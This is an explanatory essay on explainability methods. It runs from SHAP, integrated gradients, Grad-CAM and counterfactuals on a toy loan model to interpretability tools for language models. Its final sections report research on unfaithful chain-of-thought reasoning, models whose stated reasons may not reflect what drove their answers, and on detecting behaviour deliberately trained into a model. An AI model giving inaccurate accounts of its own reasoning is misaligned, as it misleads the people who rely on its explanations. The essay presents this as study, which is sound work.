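Linearity applies to models that add up separate effects. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a form that requires each feature in such a model to get the score it would get if its own effect were the whole model. If a clean record were worth 10 points to everyone, a linear method would have to give A's default −10 against any reference applicant with a clean record. The loan model is not such a sum, so linearity does not determine how to divide the extra 20 points that a clean record brings a high earner.

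*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) also lists a dummy axiom, under which a feature the model never uses must score zero, and a symmetry axiom, under which features with the same role and the same values must score equally. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, uses a different set. Its "local accuracy" is the same as completeness. "Missingness" means that a feature absent from the case gets no score. "Consistency" means that if a changed model relies on a feature at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's score must not fall. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy all three.

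The theorem holds only once someone has fixed $v(S)$, the score when some features are "missing". It doesn't determine which reference case to use, and all four rows of the table satisfy it. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the many ways of applying Shapley values make the uniqueness result "meaningless". That criticism is fair when a bank cites the theorem to show that its list of reasons is the right one, but it is too strong as a comment on the mathematics, which does rule out other ways of sharing the difference once the comparison is fixed. Bilodeau and colleagues have also proved that complete and linear scores can mislead people about how a model behaves.

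### SHAP and average applicants

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) usually replaces the single reference applicant with a collection of applicants, called background data. The scores then account for the difference between A's result and the collection's average result. The analyst must still decide who belongs in the collection and how to fill in the missing features, and these choices can be arbitrary.

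Suppose half of the bank's past applicants had high incomes and clean records, and the other half had low incomes and defaults. Their average score is 30, so A's attributions must add up to −30. The marginal version fills in the missing features from past applicants regardless of A's other features. Here it gives the average of A's results against each group, which is −20 for income and −10 for the default.

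The conditional version instead fills in the missing features from past applicants who resemble A in the features already known. Every past applicant with a low income also had a default, so learning A's income first lowers the expected score from 30 to 0, and learning about the default then changes nothing. If the default comes first, it accounts for the whole drop and income adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each feature −15, even though the model gives them different weights.

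Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way but then simplified the computation by assuming that features are independent, which leads to the marginal version. The two versions differ most clearly over features that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes, and it used only three of the ten features. The conditional version also gave scores to the other seven, while comparison with a single reference case gave them zero. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an analyst checking for fairness could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature it was supposed to ignore.

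There are also arguments for the conditional version. *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that the alternatives put too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on how features are related in the data. The marginal version also runs the model on unrealistic cases. In the example, it would need scores for low earners with clean records, although the bank had never seen any.

A regulator asking whether a model uses an applicant's sex should prefer a method that gives unused features a score of zero. But a zero would not show that the bank treats women and men alike, since other inputs can act as proxies for sex. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, cite the 2019 Apple Card case, in which women appeared to get lower credit limits than men with similar profiles even though sex was not an explicit input.

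*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, but adds that analysts typically have to estimate the distribution it requires. Cickovic and Serafino, who work on model review at the Bank of England, consider it largely impractical for routine use because it is computationally demanding and fragile when there are many features. They say the same of causal SHAP, which needs a diagram of which features cause which others, and few projects have one.

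### How software approximates Shapley values

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires $v(S)$ for every group of features. The loan model has four groups, but a model with 30 features has more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed several shortcuts, which require different kinds of access to the model.

Kernel SHAP, like LIME, is model-agnostic and fits a linear model to altered cases, but it uses the weights that make the result equal the Shapley values:

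$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

$M$ is the number of features, $|z'|$ is how many of them keep A's value in the altered case $z'$, and $\binom{M}{|z'|}$ is the number of ways to choose that many. The weight is infinite when all or none of the features keep A's value, which forces the linear model to match both A's score and the reference score exactly. Fitting the model to the loan table, with the high earner who has a clean record as the reference, gives −40 and −20 again. In practice the software samples only some of the groups, so the answers are approximate. The method also needs background data, which an outside auditor may not have even if the bank allows test queries.

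For a linear model with independent features, each feature's score can be calculated without sampling, by multiplying the feature's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If the model gives 2 points for every thousand pounds of income, someone who earns ten thousand pounds less than average gets a score of −20 for income.

TreeSHAP, a later version, uses the internal structure of decision trees, and of models that combine many trees, to calculate scores much faster than by trying every group. Such models matter for lending because one of them, gradient boosting, accounted for 32 per cent of reported uses of AI in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms that it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. However, the reference is harder to identify in TreeSHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi found the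 original description unclear about which distribution of features TreeSHAP assumed. Scott Lundberg, one of its developers, told them by email that it was "the distribution generated by the tree".

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Someone with access to a neural network's internals can calculate the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly and the others stay the same. Training uses the same calculation, so it takes little computing time and standard software includes it. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to produce saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's score for a given label.

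The loan table has no gradients, because each feature takes only two values. To define them, we can let income vary from $h = 0$ (low) to $h = 1$ (high) and the credit record from $c = 0$ (default) to $c = 1$ (clean), with a score of $30h + 10c + 20hc$, which matches the table's four scores. At A's position, where both features are 0, the gradient is 30 for income and 10 for the record, the same as in the narrow version of LIME.

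A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a case. Suppose a model adds points for income up to a certain level and none beyond it. For an applicant well above that level, the gradient for income is zero, although income earned them many points. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, considered this a basic fault and proposed integrated gradients to fix it. The method moves in a straight line from a reference case to the actual case and adds up the gradients along the way:

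$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the model, $x$ is the case to explain and $x'$ is the reference case. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the reference to the case, and the fraction inside the integral is the gradient for feature $i$ at each point on that line. The integral averages these gradients, and the formula multiplies the average by the feature's value in the case minus its value in the reference.

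The gradient for income falls steadily from 50 to 30 along the line from the high earner with a clean record to A, so its average is 40. A's income is lower by 1, which gives −40. The same steps give −20 for the record. These results match the Shapley values in this example, but the two methods can disagree. For instance, a score might be the smaller of two numbers, which are both 0 for the reference and are 1 and 3 for the case being explained. Integrated gradients then credits the first number with the whole change in the score, while the Shapley value splits the change equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

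Integrated gradients is complete and linear. Its inventors also argued that the straight line was the only path that treated interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and provides four new sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of attribution methods.

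Software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error below 5 per cent, and they recommend checking this by comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in outputs. The method needs access to the model's internals or a service that returns gradients, and it does not work on models built from decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps.

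The provider also has to choose the reference case. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest one with an output near zero and no signal, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. Lending has no obvious equivalent. A is the applicant with a score of zero, but with A's file as the reference, the method would assign no blame to B's false default.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for finding the regions of an image that support a label, since single pixels mean little to most people. The method applies to convolutional neural networks, which scan an image for patterns in successive layers. Each layer produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly a pattern appears at each place. The last convolutional layer responds to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and its maps still show roughly where those patterns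 are.

Grad-CAM first works out how much each of these maps matters for a label, and then adds them together:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the network's score for label $c$, and $A^k_{ij}$ is the value in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$. $Z$ is the number of positions in the map, so the weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average gradient over the map. ReLU changes negative values to zero. $L^c$ is a grid of scores, which the software stretches over the image as a heat map.

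This method takes one run of the network and part of a run backwards to get the gradients, which is far less computation than covering up one patch of the image after another. The user needs access to the internal layers and chooses the layer and the label. The method needs no reference case, but it is not complete, because the heat map's numbers do not add up to the score. The map is also coarse, at 14 by 14 squares for the networks in the original paper. Because ReLU removes negative numbers, an area of a scan that counted strongly against a diagnosis looks the same as one that made no difference. Selvaraju and colleagues included ReLU because without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question.

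### What people use now, and with which settings

These methods date from 2013 to 2017, apart from later versions such as TreeSHAP, and are still in regular use. In the Bank of England survey, 81 per cent of firms using AI had some explanation method, and 64 per cent used SHAP. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) interviewed 15 experts on language technology. Eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient-based methods, though the group is too small to show how common each is in the field. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that SHAP and Grad-CAM were the most common methods, appearing in 17 and seven studies respectively.

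Researchers often run several of these methods on the same model. *Towards Transparent Diagnostics* (2026) applied Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to a system that detects malaria in images. The methods can disagree about the same case, so a provider who runs several could choose which result to show. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) reports that researchers have extended Grad-CAM and related methods to transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

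The settings in a software library often determine the choices described above. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared methods using standard libraries, with 5,000 altered copies for LIME, 100 background cases for Kernel SHAP, and 50 steps from a reference of all zeros for integrated gradients. These are sensible settings for comparing methods on equal terms. A bank would still have to decide whether the 100 background cases should come from all applicants or only from those who got loans. If it used only those who got loans, all 100 would have high incomes and clean records, and A's scores would be −40 and −20. A reference of zeros is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how the analyst has scaled the data. Zero income could mean no income or, after a common kind of rescaling, an average income.

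## Counterfactuals, rules, examples, concepts and interpretable models

Feature attributions divide A's shortfall between income and the default, but they do not show what A would have needed to get the loan. From scores of −40 and −20, A might guess that a higher income would be enough, but the bank would still refuse the loan. Other methods explain a decision through a changed input, a rule, a past case or a concept. Some researchers argue that organisations making serious decisions should instead use models that people can read.

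### How software finds a counterfactual

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get the decision they wanted. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them they would have got it with an income of £45,000. The statement assumes that every other input stays the same. It does not describe the inside of the model, and most applicants would have little use for such a description.

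Anyone with the table can find the loan model's counterfactuals by hand. B has a high income, so a clean record alone would raise B's score from 30 to 60. A clean record alone would bring A's score only to 10, and a high income alone would bring it to 30, so A needs both changes.

With many inputs, software has to search. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered case $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

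Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the applicant's actual data and $y'$ is the output they want, such as a score of 50. The first term penalises missing that target, and $d$ measures how far the altered case is from the real one. The software raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. The process resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The search can settle on a poor answer, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

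They suggest measuring distance with

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

This formula divides the change in each feature $k$ by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of people's values from the median value. A change of £1,000 therefore counts for less when incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute changes also tends to give answers that alter only a few features. The formula does not suit yes-or-no features. If most applicants have clean records, the MAD for the record is zero, so the division fails. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, instead count any change of category as a distance of 1.

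The choice of distance can greatly change the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With plain squared distance and race limited to its two recorded values, the search changed the student's race to white and raised the grade average to an unrealistic 5.3. With the MAD formula, it changed the race and raised the exam score to 33.5, but left the grade average unchanged.

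Both answers showed that the network depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race made no difference, because each counterfactual covers only some of the facts a decision depends on.

### Choosing which counterfactual to give

Only one row of the loan table leads to a loan, so each applicant has only one counterfactual. More detailed data would give A a choice. Suppose the bank scores income and credit record on scales from 0 to 1, using the formula $30h+10c+20hc$ from the discussion of gradients, and the record improves gradually as a default ages. A starts at 0 on both scales and would reach 50 points with an income of 1 and a record of about 0.67, or with an income of 0.8 and a record of 1. The first option is nearer if both scales count equally, but the second is nearer if a change in income counts double.

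Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that scaling features by the spread of the data is somewhat arbitrary for the person who must act. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor's data might equate it with $10,000. A better measure would be how hard each change would be for the applicant, but this differs from person to person and lenders rarely know it.

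Mothilal and colleagues generate a set of several counterfactuals. Their search favours sets whose suggestions would reverse the decision, stay close to the applicant's data and differ from one another. Users can also limit the search, for instance by ruling out incomes above a certain level. The applicant can then choose the most practical option. However, as Barocas and colleagues note, a lender that gives out enough counterfactuals eventually reveals its model, so it has a reason to offer only a few.

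The lender's interests may also affect which counterfactuals it offers. Loans come at different interest rates, and each rate can have its own counterfactual. A lender could tell applicants how to qualify for the rate that earns it the most, and they might not realise that different changes could get them a cheaper loan. Counterfactuals can also hide the factor that mattered most, because a search for the easiest change would tend to pass over something the applicant cannot change, even if the model relied heavily on it.

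### From a changed input to an action

Recourse is what a person can change about themselves to get a different decision in future. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned this into a search over actions:

$$\min_{a}\ \mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+a)=+1,\quad a\in A(x)$$

An action $a$ is a set of changes to the person's features, $+1$ is the decision the person wants, and $A(x)$ is the set of actions open to that person, which excludes changes such as becoming younger or giving back a doctorate. For linear models, standard optimisation software found the easiest action, or proved that none exists, in under a tenth of a second in the paper's experiments.

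A's default is genuine. If A can raise their income but cannot remove the default, the highest score A can reach is 30, and A has no recourse. This would still be true if the bank published the whole table. Ustun and colleagues stress that even simple, transparent models can leave people without recourse, and that raising the decision threshold can take recourse away. With a threshold of 30, for example, A could get the loan by earning more.

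Changing one feature in the real world often changes others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender requires the salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. An ordinary search would suggest raising the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000. But if people save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the applicant reaches the threshold.

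Side effects can also make a suggestion fail. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who takes a better-paid job after a lender suggests a higher income. Changing jobs resets their length of employment, which may lead to another refusal. Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the intervention that requires the least effort, using a causal model to predict its effects on the other features. This is the right question, but answering it requires knowing how the features affect one another, which a bank may not know. *FACE* (2019) instead looks for paths of change through regions of the data with many real cases, to avoid suggesting a combination of features that hardly anyone has.

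Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out, partly so that people could use counterfactuals to check their own data for mistakes. The simple counterfactual is accurate for B because correcting a false entry does not alter B's income. B does not need recourse, though, because nothing about B has to change. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, draw the same distinction between recourse, which aims at a future decision, and contestability, which aims to undo a past one.

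Recourse also takes time, and lenders regularly retrain their models. An applicant might spend two years following a suggestion and then be assessed by a different model. Barocas and colleagues report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that anyone who made the suggested changes would get the loan.

### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, developed a method that finds rules which hold a decision in place. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the person's case, under which the model nearly always gives the same output whatever the other features are. A rule $R$ is an anchor for case $x$ if

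$$P_{z\sim D(\cdot\mid R)}\big[f(z)=f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \tau$$

$D(\cdot\mid R)$ is a collection of altered cases that satisfy the rule. The probability on the left is the rule's precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues set the required level $\tau$ at 0.95. A rule's coverage is the share of all altered cases to which it applies, and the method selects for wide coverage.

"The record shows a default" is an anchor for both applicants with a precision of 100 per cent, because the bank refuses defaulters at either income. A could learn from this rule that a raise alone will not help. "Low income" is also an anchor for A. Neither rule shows A how to get a loan, and a letter that gave only one of them would leave out a second sufficient reason for refusal.

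In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model made of 400 decision trees that predicted whether loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. A credit score of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For scores from 649 to 699, the rule for predicting a good loan also required a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

The software builds a rule one condition at a time and estimates its precision by running altered cases through the model. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) explains that the exact precision is generally impossible to calculate, and that the standard software looks for the shortest rule as a proxy for the one with the widest coverage. The result also depends on which altered cases the analyst uses. If 96 per cent of the high earners among them have clean records, "high income" qualifies as an anchor for getting a loan. B, who has a high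 income and a recorded default, would be in the other 4 per cent.

### Global surrogates

A regulator may want an overview of the whole model. An analyst can provide one by training a global surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box. The surrogate is trained on ordinary cases labelled with the black box's outputs instead of the real results. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, trained a decision tree this way to explain a random forest (a combination of many trees) that predicted diabetes risk. They generated new cases for the forest to classify so that the tree would not fit only the patients they already had.

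Analysts usually judge a surrogate by how often it agrees with the original model. Suppose again that half the bank's past applicants had high incomes and clean records and the other half had low incomes and defaults. "Lend to high earners" matches the bank's decision in every past case, and so does "lend to people with clean records". The first rule wrongly predicts that B, a high earner without a clean record, will get a loan. The second correctly predicts that the bank will refuse B, but wrongly predicts that it will lend to a low earner with a clean record. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) lists it as a drawback of surrogates that trees with different structures can explain the same black box.

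Even a surrogate that matches all of a model's predictions may reach them in a different way. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) separates external fidelity (agreement in predictions) from internal fidelity (agreement in how the models reach them). Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies a similar distinction to COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may instead use only features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. Her objection is a good one against a claim about how COMPAS works, but it does not show that COMPAS treats Black and white defendants equally.

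*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes Vidal and Schiffer's method for turning a random forest into a single decision tree that gives the same output for every input. The tree may still be far too big to read, and checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

### Prototypes, similar cases and influence functions

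People often explain a judgement by pointing to a similar case. A bank could show B past applicants it refused who also had high incomes and defaults. To describe a whole dataset, an analyst can select typical cases, called prototypes, and add "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. Examples are easy to understand, but they leave the reader to work out which similarities mattered, so B might wrongly conclude that high earners never get loans.

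Rudin describes neural networks that use prototypes to calculate their predictions. To identify a bird, such a network compares parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head and throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities. A person can see which parts the network matched and how much each match counted. However, the network has learned its own measure of similarity, so it may remain unclear why two parts count as similar.

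Influence functions trace an output back to the training data. The direct way to find out how a past loan $z$ affected B's score is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the scores. Influence functions estimate the difference without retraining:

$$\Delta f(x)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

$\Delta f(x)$ is how much the score of case $x$ would have changed if the developers had left out $z$. The number of past loans is $n$, the model's weights are $\theta$, and the model's error on $z$ is $L(z)$. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the average error as the weights change. The terms from $H^{-1}$ onwards estimate how the weights would shift without $z$, and $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ converts that shift into a change in score. For large networks, $H$ is too big to calculate in full, so developers use approximations.

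This could help an engineer find mislabelled loans that made the model penalise defaults too heavily. It would not show why B was refused, because the false entry is in B's file, not in the training data.

### Concepts

Heat maps show where a network found something in an image but not what it found. Concept methods explain a model in terms that people already use. Innani and colleagues give dead tissue and dividing cells as examples from pathology. They describe testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) as a way to probe how sensitive a trained model is to concepts chosen in advance.

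To run the test, an analyst collects images that show the concept and others that do not, and records the network's internal values for each at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction from the images without the concept to those with it is the concept activation vector. The analyst shifts the internal values of many images slightly in that direction and counts how often the score for a diagnosis rises. If it rises for 90 per cent of the images that the network labels as cancer, the cancer score usually rises with the concept. This result describes the set of images and does not explain any one patient's diagnosis. The method can also only test concepts that the analyst has thought of.

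A concept-bottleneck model is built to predict which concepts are present and then choose a label from those predictions alone. A bank's version might estimate "steady income" and "good repayment history" before deciding. If the model wrongly estimated that B had a poor repayment history, an officer who knew that B had never defaulted could correct the estimate and run the last step again. The step from the raw data to the concepts can still be a black box.

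### Interpretable models

With an interpretable model, the explanation is the calculation itself. The simplest interpretable models are short lists of rules and small decision trees. Two questions, whether the applicant has a high income and whether the record is clean, are enough to reproduce all of the bank's decisions.

A sparse scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. Rudin gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison. It has five items about age and previous arrests, each of which adds or subtracts one point. A 20-year-old with two previous arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1 per cent. An algorithm chooses the items and points from data, although the resulting table looks handmade.

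An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so a reader can see how the score changes with income while everything else stays the same. A purely additive model cannot reproduce the loan scores exactly. The closest one is the broad LIME model described earlier, which gives scores of −5, 15, 35 and 55. With a threshold of 50, it makes the same four decisions as the original, so a bank that needs only a yes or no could use the simpler model without changing any of them.

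Finding a good interpretable model can be harder than training a black box. One approach is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,f\text{ misclassifies case }i\,]+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{size}(f)$$

The first part is the error rate on the $n$ training cases. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the model gains another rule only if that rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible models to try them all, but Rudin reports that the CORELS algorithm took under a minute to find the best rule list for a Florida dataset on reoffending.

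Even a readable model helps only people who are allowed to see it, and Rudin suspects that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. A reader also can't tell from the formula whether the input data are true. B would still be refused under the two-question model, though it would be obvious that the record was the reason.

### Rudin's argument and the dispute over accuracy

Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If it matches only 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person cannot tell. This is a strong argument against surrogates but a weaker one against counterfactuals, because a statement such as "with a clean record, you would have got the loan" can be exactly true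 without reproducing the whole model. Rudin instead objects to counterfactuals because lenders do not know which change would be easiest for the applicant.

Her other arguments are about whether people can find mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, over half of the completed forms will contain an error. Judges may also need to take account of facts outside the model, such as the seriousness of the current crime, which COMPAS ignores. With a readable model, they could see which facts it leaves out.

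The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2018 that interpretable models are not accurate enough for many uses and that almost no rule-based system can handle text or images. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for tables of meaningful features. On the Florida data, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

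Rudin also suggests why this might be common. Limited data often allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which researchers call a Rashomon set, and a large set is likely to include a simple model. This is plausible but not guaranteed for any particular dataset. Models in the set can disagree about individuals, so a bank's choice of model may also determine which applicants it refuses.

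The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Rudin's best evidence concerns tabular data and Ribeiro and colleagues' clearest examples are text and images. For images, Rudin reports that prototype networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from, though harder to train. These comparisons date from 2019 or earlier, so they do not show how simple models compare with the best current ones. A lender can find out by testing both on its own data. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Her stricter proposal is to ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well.

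## Explaining language models: internal analysis and stated reasoning

A bank can replace a credit-scoring model with a short list of rules, but it can't replace a system that reads documents and writes letters that way. Suppose the bank now uses a language model that reads B's application form, queries a credit database, writes a page of notes and then writes the refusal letter. The two main ways to find out why it refused are to analyse the numbers inside the network and to read what the model wrote about its decision.

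### Why scores for individual inputs are not enough

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. A feature attribution explains one output, so each token needs its own set of scores. If B's file has 3,000 tokens and the letter has 500, the file alone requires 1.5 million scores. An analyst could explain only the word "refuse", but by then the notes might already contain "high risk", and most of the attribution would probably go to that phrase. B would still not know where "high risk" came from. The scores would also not show why the system ran one database search and not another, although a search under the wrong name could have decided the case.

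Scores also do not show how the model used a word. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of computer code. The code contained a function whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but 26 of the model's 30 responses misstated this range. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses misstated it. High scores for "max" and "min" would have identified the right words, but the renaming also showed that the model had relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

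This is a counterfactual explanation for text. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the method compares how often a behaviour occurs instead of comparing single outputs. Karvonen and colleagues automated the search with a second language model that looks for odd behaviour, proposes causes and tests each one by editing the prompt. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

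### Splitting activations into features

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local explanations of particular outputs from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. The two overlap in practice, since researchers often study the inner workings to explain a single output.

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number is hard to interpret because it usually helps to represent many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. They call these patterns features, though they are not inputs like income or credit record. In symbols, the autoencoder computes

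$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a+b_e),\qquad \hat a=W_d f+b_d$$

and training minimises

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $f$ is the list of feature strengths and $\hat a$ is the reconstruction. Training sets the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$. ReLU sets negative values to zero, as in Grad-CAM. The first part of the training target penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but usually a worse reconstruction.

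The features come without names, so an analyst, or more often another language model, labels each one by reading the passages that activate it most. If those passages all concern missed payments, the label might be "missed payment". The label is a guess, because the feature may also respond to text that nobody checked.

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in the network, but not how the network uses them to compute what comes next. A transcoder has a similar form, but researchers train it to predict a component's output from its input. It can therefore replace that component, which lets researchers calculate how features in one layer affect features in later ones.

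### Linking features and testing the links

An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects for one prompt. It links the input tokens to the active features, the features to one another, and the last features to the output token. A link's strength is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by the effect of each unit of that activity on the later feature. If "missed payment" has an activity of 2 in B's case, and each unit adds 3 to "high risk", the link has a strength of 6. If the total input to "high risk" is 8, the other 2 come from elsewhere. Analysts usually remove weak links to make the graph readable.

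Transcoders do not reproduce the original components perfectly, so the graph includes uninterpretable error terms for what they miss. The usual calculation also holds the attention weights fixed, so it can show that information from the line about the default reached "high risk", but not why the model gave that line so much weight.

Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, researchers need to test its links on the original. In B's case, they could remove the "missed payment" feature from the activations, let the model continue, and see whether "high risk" weakens and a refusal becomes less likely. They could also use activation patching, which here means copying in activations from a run with a clean record. As a control, they could make changes of the same size in random directions, since any large disturbance might alter the output. If removing the feature makes no difference,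 the link may be wrong, or the model may have another route to the same answer. A successful test supports one link on one prompt and does not show that the graph is complete.

### How much of a model's behaviour this accounts for

An explanation can reconstruct a model's activations well and still fail to explain its behaviour, because the small part it misses may have decided the output. Karvonen and colleagues tested behaviour directly by giving another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asking how likely the edit was to change a particular behaviour. Each edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by either at least 50 percentage points or no more than 15. Sometimes Opus could also use a tool that read the original model's activations.

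None of the three tools tested, which included sparse autoencoders, improved predictions over reading the transcript alone. The result was the same for both models under study and when either GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool, which describes activations in ordinary sentences, stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

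Similar tools have helped investigators find behaviour researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such behaviour is easier to find because it leaves concepts unrelated to the prompt in the model's activations. B's refusal is more like the ordinary cases, where something in the file is the cause.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to infer a model's reasons from a list of active features, but the study did not test attribution graphs, so what they can do remains open. It also excluded interventions because they are too similar to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would need to trace the connections.

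### The model's own account

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Models trained to write long chains of thought are called reasoning models. The chain of thought can influence the answer because the model processes it first. A user can also ask for a justification afterwards, but it cannot have influenced a decision that the model had already made.

A model may write out a chain of thought before its answer without the reasoning affecting that answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test in which researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as it does after all ten, the other nine probably did not affect the decision. The test only measures whether the reasoning was needed, so those nine sentences might still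 describe the cause of the decision correctly.

A model's after-the-fact justifications would be more credible if the model had special access to its own workings. Karvonen and colleagues tested for such access by training two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own and each other's behaviour. Both learned to do this, but neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could. Earlier studies disagree on whether models have such access, and the result may not hold for larger models.

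### Planting a hint

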